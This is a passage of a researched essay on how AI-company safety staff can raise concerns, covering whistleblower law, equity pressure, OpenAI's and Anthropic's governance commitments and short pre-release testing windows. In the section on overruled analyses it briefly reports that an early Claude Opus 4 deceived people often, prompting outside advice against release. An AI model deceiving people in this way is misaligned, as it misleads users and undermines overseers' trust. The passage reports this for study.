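It is unclear how many people the clause silenced. A former employee who later worked at METR, a group that tests AI models, commented on the forum post that financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In their experience, researchers stayed quiet more because of confidentiality agreements and the fear that a company would stop cooperating with them or make life harder for their colleagues. But people willing to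 discuss their agreements publicly were probably less intimidated than others.

### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. The signatories argued that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

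According to Whistleblower Network News, they asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous channels to their boards and to regulators, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who go public. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let employees decide when to make confidential information public.

Signing does not seem to have ruined careers. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, reports that Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind and that two of the former OpenAI signatories now work at Anthropic. But their skills were scarce, and employees in less demand could not count on the same treatment.

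In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that under these agreements staff needed the company's consent to give information to federal authorities and waived their right to whistleblower rewards. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, one told *The Washington Post* that the contracts showed the company did not want employees "talking to federal regulators". OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

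The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements required employees to give up whistleblower rewards.

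### What the companies promise in 2026

OpenAI has not gone back to the old terms. In its current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation, and it tells managers to pass concerns on promptly. The 2024 version already stated that OpenAI does not prohibit anyone from reporting to government agencies. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates the new policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers. Before this revision, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint.

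Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements after the events of May 2024, and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns. In November 2025, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI both said they had a whistleblowing policy but had not published it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The Information reports that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when the group campaigned to get these policies published.

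These policies are promises by the employer, and staff remain at-will employees. A manager can still dismiss an evaluator and cite a reason unrelated to any complaint, and the evaluator has to show that the reason is false.

### How equity discourages dissent without any special clause

A company can put pressure on employees without threatening their vested equity, because much of their pay has yet to vest. Grants typically vest over four years, with nothing vesting until the end of the first. If an evaluator receives shares worth $8 million on these terms, about $167,000 vests each month after the first year, and the evaluator loses $4 million if the company dismisses them after two years. A biologist whom the EPA dismissed lost a salary, which was serious, but did not also forfeit several million dollars.

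The loss can be much larger if the company is growing. Investors valued Anthropic at $58 billion before its first employee share sale in May 2025, and at $1.5 trillion when it listed 18 months later. The share price rose by less because the company issued new shares, but an employee who resigned over a safety dispute in 2025 still gave up a great deal.

Unlisted companies also decide when staff may sell their shares. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) relays an estimate that OpenAI had held at least eight company-run sales in five years, which paid employees more than $9 billion. Between sales, employees can owe tax on shares they cannot sell. The former employee who went to METR wanted to sell sooner to avoid a conflict of interest but had to wait for a sale, and OpenAI did not let them donate the equity or give it to a colleague. Anthropic also restricted transfers. In May 2026, it named eight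 firms offering its shares without authorisation and told investors that such purchases would not be valid, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026).

By the time of the listing, Anthropic's staff held about $232 billion in equity, or roughly $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The average is misleading because early employees own so much. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million, so a typical stake may be closer to $10 million.

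Equity stakes of this size can also make dissent easier. Someone who has already sold $5 million of shares can afford to resign and pay a lawyer. But an advocate who argues for delaying a model is proposing something that could reduce their colleagues' wealth. At Millstone, where only jobs were at stake, a co-worker accused George Galatis of taking food from his daughter.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

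Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock that day and a further 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. As these limits expire, the company loses control over when staff can sell vested shares. However, insider trading law forbids employees to sell on the basis of important information that the public does not have, so an evaluator who has just found a reason to postpone a major release might have to keep the shares until that information is public.

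OpenAI has not yet gone public. It filed draft IPO paperwork in June 2026 but has since delayed the offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

The listing brought Anthropic under the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. The section bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud, certain other frauds, or violations of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who faces retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

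The whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not cover reports to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states, whose decisions bind federal judges in California, ruled against two Boeing auditors who were fired after talking to a Seattle newspaper. The auditors checked the company's financial controls, which made them internal safety advocates of a sort.

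The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already applied to both companies. It offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in a successful SEC case worth more than $1 million, and double back pay if their employer retaliates. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the protection against retaliation covers only employees who have reported to the SEC, so an internal complaint alone does not qualify.

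Both laws concern fraud and other breaches, so neither helps a researcher who only believes that a lawful release is too dangerous. That changes if the company misleads its investors about safety. If Anthropic told shareholders that it had completed every test in its safety framework, an evaluator who knew it had skipped one could report a possible securities violation. Such a claim is easier to bring against a listed company, because it must keep making public statements about its business and risks.

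Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to go further and pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law, as federal employees are already protected.

### Legitimate secrets and the immunity for reports to government

Developers have good reasons to keep some safety work confidential. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone else do the same, and a description of the systems that store a model could help a thief steal it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the material concerned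 the design of the company's infrastructure. Companies also hold users' private data and research that rivals would copy. Staff may write more bluntly when they don't expect publication, an argument agencies also make for withholding internal memos.

None of this justifies a ban on criticism that draws only on public information, or a ban on revealing that the first ban exists.

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An unpublished evaluation could easily qualify, since it may describe a model's weaknesses and the methods for finding them. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and similar state laws, a company can sue an employee who discloses such information, and deliberate theft can be a crime.

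The 2016 Act also gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee may also use the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

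An evaluator who suspects that a published safety claim is fraudulent could therefore give the underlying test results to a state attorney general, but would have no immunity for sending them to a journalist, or for sending them to the attorney general merely because the model was alarming. The immunity also does not bar the company from dismissing the evaluator, so protection from retaliation has to come from another law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote after the OpenAI dismissals that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably should not be one.

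### How an overruled analysis gets out

A private developer does not have to keep an administrative record, so outsiders learn of an overruled safety warning only if the company publishes it, a regulator or an opponent in court obtains it, or somebody leaks it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived people so often. Anthropic changed the model and reported that the finished version still behaved deceptively in some tests, but much less often. Readers could compare the advice with the decision, as Judge Griesa did with the two Westway statements, only because Anthropic had chosen to include the advice.

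A regulator can demand documents that no company would publish. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in October 2026 in an inquiry into cybersecurity risks from its models, and the Federal Trade Commission opened its own investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Investigators could use such demands to obtain an evaluator's original report. But the public may never see it, because investigators usually keep evidence confidential, and California's SB 53 exempts the incident reports it requires from public records requests.

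During discovery in a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers can question witnesses under oath. In October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified in Elon Musk's case against the company that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for independent board members. Former employees can also volunteer evidence. Todor Markov, who had left for Anthropic, stated in a declaration in the same case that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Musk could sue because he had helped to found and fund OpenAI, but a member of the public who is worried about a model usually has no legal claim. Judges also often let companies keep sensitive documents sealed.

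Employees can leak information without a lawsuit, but they risk their jobs and seldom give a full picture. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune (2024) reported that the team did not get it. Withholding the computing power limited what the team could find out. By the time the shortfall became public, OpenAI had already broken up the team, so the disclosure could not help it. Piper's reports came out the same month and had a much quicker effect, probably because she could publish the contracts and the executives' signatures.

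## OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's trust as sources of authority for safety staff

A safety researcher who wants an AI developer to delay a model usually can't cite a statute, but may be able to cite the company's own promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have made unusually strong promises. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release, and a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares has chosen most of Anthropic's directors. However, outsiders can enforce only some of these promises, and both companies have revised them.

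### What the OpenAI Charter promises

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

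An employee can quote the Charter in a meeting, but it is hard to use as a rule. It does not mention evaluators or set any tests that a model must pass, and it leaves open who decides when a rival is close enough to building AGI that OpenAI should stop competing and help. Courts normally enforce a fiduciary duty for the person owed it, but the Charter's duty is to humanity, which cannot sue.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026), a ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. From then on, the safety staff worked for a business with investors instead of the nonprofit, whose board was supposed to control that business.

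OpenAI has since changed how it describes its aims. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's filings over the years and found that in 2016 and 2017 the company described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, which according to index.vn do not mention stepping aside for another project. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so an employee can still cite the old promise, but can expect a manager to cite the newer document.

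### The board's dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when he returned, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

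OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI later agreed that the board had acted within its discretion. But the directors had barely explained their decision, and Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees. The employees were also about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. No court or regulator had ordered the dismissal, so the board had nobody to back it up once employees and investors objected.

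The board's dismissal of Altman does not clearly show whether a nonprofit board can protect safety work. The law firm concluded that the board dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If so, the directors had been relying on the chief executive to tell them how well the company was doing the safety work they were supposed to oversee.

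### What the attorneys general obtained in 2025

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. Opponents, including former OpenAI employees, appealed to both. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that removing the nonprofit's control would violate its directors' duty to its beneficiaries, because OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and building AGI was only a means to that.

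OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to pressure from the two attorneys general. In October, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose founding documents commit it to a stated public benefit as well as to profit. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint that company's directors and can also remove them.

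The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, lets the Safety and Security Committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models". This power is the most important term for safety staff. The committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors, can use it even if a model is below the danger levels at which OpenAI's own rules would prevent a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

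The committee therefore has the veto that evaluators lack, but the memorandum does not give evaluators any right to put a case to it. Every member except the chair can also sit on the company's board. The memorandum does not require the committee to publish its decisions either, so outsiders might never find out if it considered halting a model and decided not to. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed and so hardly weakens his point.

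California's attorney general can enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent, so it is much harder to change than an ordinary company policy. But several of its terms require OpenAI only to give notice. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or in who controls it, and must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's powers. An attorney general who objected would have to negotiate or sue.

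A judge could probably order OpenAI to keep the committee but not tell the committee which models to stop. Judges face a similar limit under NEPA, but they can examine an administrative record, which OpenAI has no duty to create. It would be hard to prove that a director had thought about the share price when voting on a release.

The attorneys general can also learn about problems before they sue. California's office can meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The memorandum does not mention meetings with the people who test the models, so the office may hear about a safety dispute mainly from the managers whose view prevailed.

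### Musk v. OpenAI and the right to enforce a charity's purpose

Musk's lawsuit raised the question of whether anyone besides an attorney general could enforce OpenAI's founding purposes. He had donated about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued, claiming that OpenAI had accepted the money on condition that it remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that it had broken this charitable trust.

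OpenAI (2025) replied that Musk had no standing, partly because he had given the money through intermediaries. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland, rejected the argument in early 2026. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed lawsuits by people with a "special interest" in the charity, such as its trustees, because attorneys general could not police every charity alone. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who gives money for a particular purpose also qualifies.

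The case went to trial in April 2026, and on 18 May a jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Fortune (2026) notes that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

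Her ruling on donors does little to help staff. Members of the public cannot sue, because the California court wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. An employee who has not given money to OpenAI would have to persuade a judge that working there creates a special interest in its mission. A director has a much better claim, so Toner and McCauley might have been able to sue while they were on the board.

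The deadline for suing is another obstacle. Musk had three years from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have known the full extent until 2023. Safety commitments can also weaken gradually, and someone who waits for clear proof of a breach may lose the right to sue over it.

The lawsuit revealed evidence that no company policy would have revealed. In November 2017, shortly after telling Musk that he wanted to continue with the nonprofit, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes: "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He testified at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The notes show how little employees can know about whether their leaders intend to keep a promise, though they do not prove that Brockman meant to deceive anyone.

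### Anthropic's public benefit status and its Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, but does not say how much weight each should get. A decision satisfies the duty if the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it. Directors who released a model over an evaluator's objection would rarely fail that test.

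Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and together they normally need to own at least 2 per cent of the company. For a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2 per cent. Many Anthropic employees own more than $2 million of shares, but they would still have to win under a test that favours the directors.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a different kind of pressure, because it can choose and remove directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that its power would grow until it could elect a majority of the board. The Trust has five seats, and its members may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the Trust became a majority in 2026 with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug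 company Novartis.

A board with that majority could replace a chief executive who ignored safety warnings, but the trustees cannot stop a release themselves. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that a board's right to dismiss a chief executive may have little effect if the staff and investors side with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees now have much more money at stake than OpenAI's did then.

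### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is the document that deals most directly with safety staff. The version that took effect in July requires a Responsible Scaling Officer's approval for relevant decisions about developing and releasing models. The officer also oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources. Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish, a fellow Anthropic founder, in October 2024, according to AI Productivity.

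Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, record its findings, and protect the person from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and may tell the public.

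This is an advantage over the Charter because an evaluator can claim that the company skipped a particular step, and somebody has to answer. The weakness is that the same officer approves releases, interprets the policy in unclear cases and receives complaints that the company has broken it. A founder with a large shareholding is also not a neutral judge of whether a delay is worth the cost.

The policy gives other employees a part in checking the company's claims. Anthropic publishes redacted Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. It shows at least 200 employees the full text so they can object if the public version is misleading. The Trust can require outside experts to review a report, and it must approve the choice of experts. The experts may publish their disagreements as long as they do not reveal confidential information. About once a year, another outside reviewer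 checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

In an October 2024 account of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted in its public log that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In response to the late tests, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That may well be true, but a regulated company usually cannot extend its own deadlines after missing one.

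### Which commitments Anthropic has revised

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees cannot veto changes. Some revisions gave safety staff or outsiders more power, and others relaxed a commitment.

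| Date | Earlier commitment | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluation at least every three months | Every six months |
| May 2025 | Security standard excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | Excluded all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
| February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did | Firm promise to delay only in specified competitive situations |
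| April 2026 | No power for the Trust to call for outside review of Risk Reports | Trust can request a review and must approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted Risk Reports | At least 200 employees see them; the rest see a lightly redacted version |

The February 2026 revision of Anthropic's scaling policy was the most important. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under that promise, an evaluator who found that a model had crossed a danger level could argue that the policy required a pause.

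Under the new version, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards. It says it may also pause in other circumstances. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may become less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

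The argument is reasonable, but it gives an internal safety advocate more to prove. To rely on the firm promise, the advocate must show that the model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate, and must also have evidence about other companies' unreleased models or private safety work, which an evaluator is unlikely to have.

Anthropic also stopped listing the safeguards it would require at future danger levels, because it found fixed lists too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This may produce better safety work, since a company can satisfy a list without reducing the danger. But an employee can easily show that a required control is missing, while a complaint about a weak argument tends to end in a difference of opinion.

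### How these promises compare with a statute

NEPA is a useful comparison because it created work for specialists inside agencies without giving them a veto. The table compares it with the companies' commitments.

| Source of authority | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Role for safety staff | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | OpenAI | Nobody directly; attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's legal purpose | None named | Criticism, or possibly an action by an attorney general |
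| OpenAI's agreement with California | OpenAI and the attorney general together | The attorney general, in court | A board committee can halt releases; evaluators have no stated role | A court could order OpenAI to comply |
| Anthropic's benefit status and Trust | Stockholders and the board, with the trustees for most changes to the Trust | Stockholders with enough shares; the Trust by replacing directors | None named | A lawsuit over the directors' balance, or new directors |
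| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust | Anthropic | A named officer approves releases; staff can report breaches | An internal investigation, with notice to the board in serious cases |
| NEPA | Congress | People harmed by the decision, in court | Agencies must use specialists from several disciplines | A court can set the decision aside or halt the project |

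OpenAI's agreement with California is the closest to a statute, because OpenAI cannot rewrite it alone and an outsider can sue the company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has much more detail about what staff can do, but Anthropic judges its own compliance. Neither company's staff have both a defined role and an outsider who can enforce it. A few state laws now make parts of such frameworks binding, though Anthropic handles its legal obligations in separate documents and still calls its policy voluntary.

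### Arguments for relying on company commitments

A company can correct its own rules quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026, and some changes fixed definitions that had proved unclear. In July, it revised the test for whether AI had dramatically sped up AI research, after discussing what should happen if AI's contribution only offset a slowdown from other causes. Congress would probably have taken years to amend a statutory definition, and the technology would have changed again by then.

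The people who write these policies also know the models well. A legislator in 2023 would have struggled to specify which abilities make a model dangerous or how to test for them. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so these early attempts were useful even to people who do not trust the companies to regulate themselves.

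Companies can also promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's committee can stop an AI model that has passed the company's own tests, a power no federal statute gives to any committee. A sympathetic executive can act on a researcher's warning the same afternoon, whereas the Westway plaintiffs spent four years in court.

One objection to relying on a company's promises is that the company can weaken them as quickly as it can improve them. It has the strongest reason to weaken a promise when keeping it would be expensive, which is also when an internal safety advocate most needs it. Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. The company explained that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by insiders. Even if that was right, an employee who had planned to cite the old wording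 could no longer do so.

Anthropic's explanation for its February 2026 revision is also an argument for legislation. If a developer cannot keep a safety promise while its competitors ignore theirs, a rule that binds all of them removes much of the problem. The company similarly writes in the policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

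## Time for safety testing before a model release, compared with environmental review

An evaluator who gets a model a week before its release may find problems but has little time to get them fixed. Outside testers had between three working days and two weeks with new models in the 2026 cases where the length of access is public. Federal agencies took a median of 2.2 years to complete the environmental impact statements they finished in 2024. These figures aren't quite comparable, because a developer's own staff can start testing earlier than outsiders, but companies seldom publish how long their staff had.

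### How long an environmental review takes

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements. The Council counted from the notice of intent, in which an agency announces the review, to the final statement. The median time fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. Agencies finished 41 per cent of their 2024 statements within two years.

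The mean is higher because a few reviews take very long, including 15 that took between 13 and 14 years. The Council gives recent means only for the longer period that ends with the agency's formal decision. For 2021 to 2024, that mean was 3.8 years and the median was 2.5 years.

The Council's figures include months when work stopped because an applicant changed its plans or the money ran out. Agencies handle about 99 per cent of their reviews without a full statement, using a shorter environmental assessment or an exemption for routine actions. The Transportation Department's environmental assessments took 9.6 months on average.

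In 2023 Congress limited agencies to two years for an impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment. An agency can extend the limit in writing, but only by as much time as it needs to finish, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). A company waiting for a permit can sue if the agency misses the deadline. Before this, lawsuits under NEPA had mostly come from people who thought an agency had studied too little.

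The Trump administration has since gone much further. In 2025 the Council withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations and left each agency to write its own procedures. That April the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures for energy and mining projects, which allow about 14 days for an environmental assessment and about 28 days for a full statement. A month later it approved a uranium mine in Utah after a review of less than two weeks. In July Congress also allowed project sponsors to pay a fee to get a full statement within a year. The emergency procedures give an Interior Department biologist about as much time to review a project as an outside tester gets to test an AI model.

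### What analysts could do with two years

Some facts about a river can be observed only at certain times of year. The survey that rescued the biologists' case against Westway ran for twelve months, and the fish it found were there mainly in winter. A biologist with 28 days has to rely on existing data, which the project's developer may have supplied.

Environmental review also gave outsiders time to take part. Under the Council's old regulations, an agency had to allow at least 45 days for comments on a draft. It then had to wait at least 30 days between the final statement and the decision, and the median wait was 2.8 months. Opponents used these periods to find experts, raise money and hire a lawyer, and their lawsuits gave the agency's specialists outside leverage. The Interior Department and several other agencies have now made publishing a draft optional, which may weaken that leverage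 more than the shorter deadlines do.

Some evidence suggests that slower reviews also hold up better in court. R Street (2021), a think tank that favours free markets, reported a correlation between the time agencies spent preparing their documents and their victories in court. The Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face a lawsuit. But it also approves logging, which attracts lawsuits however long the review takes, so its speed may not explain the difference.

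### GPT-4o and the reports of 2025

The best-known dispute about testing time at an AI developer concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI admitted that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

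OpenAI's system card gives a longer timetable. According to miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, outside red-teamers had access to snapshots of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch. An AI model largely compiled the post from developers' and testers' own reports, and a person spot-checked it. Both accounts could easily be true, because red-teamers can probe an unfinished model for months while the team that tests for catastrophic risks gets only a week with a nearly final version.

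In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Some testers of its next model had less than a week, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

The published testing windows from that period were short, but they did not steadily shrink. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. It then had about three weeks for OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 four weeks before its August release. The bad press may have led OpenAI to allow more time, though the company may also have considered GPT-5 a more important launch.

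### Releases and outside testing in 2026

The table lists the main Anthropic releases of 2026 and two from OpenAI, with what is known about outside testing. It leaves out some models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, so the gaps between releases were often shorter than the table shows. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Time since the developer's previous model listed | Outside testing before release |
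|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | – | UK AI Security Institute, 3 working days; its US counterpart, one week |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, to selected organisations | 61 days | METR, a limited period in March |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 63 days | METR, 38 software tasks and one research task |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 84 days | METR, 10 business days; UK institute reportedly had no access to Mythos |
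| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 days | METR, 10 business days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 48 days | METR, on an early snapshot, with findings dated 23 September |
| GPT-5.5 | April | – | SecureBio, 2 to 9 April |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Late June | 8 to 11 weeks | METR, on the final version |

Google has published less about timing. Miclchen's list of models with known testing periods includes only one Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024. Its outside testers had "a number of weeks".

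Short access affected what testers could conclude. Apollo Research, whose advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 appeared in Anthropic's system card, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release. It declined to give a formal assessment because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) chose a "minimal set of tasks" to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to establish one, so METR used other evidence to judge that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

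For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and on what it knew of earlier models. It ran a few tests of its own during its ten business days of access. This is a sensible way to use a short period, but it makes the outside evaluator dependent on the company's own figures. METR (2026) also had ten business days with Opus 5.5, and did not try to assess whether that model behaved as intended.

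Access also depends on the developer's goodwill. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to similar US organisations but left out the UK institute for the first time. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and METR had half that minimum.

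### What the developers reply

Developers argue that automation has made testing much faster. OpenAI made this argument to the *Financial Times* in 2025, and Anthropic relied on an "automated alignment assessment" when it reported that Mythos 5 seldom deceived people or helped them misuse it. A computer can run thousands of such tests overnight, so developers can do more testing in a week in 2026 than they could in 2023.

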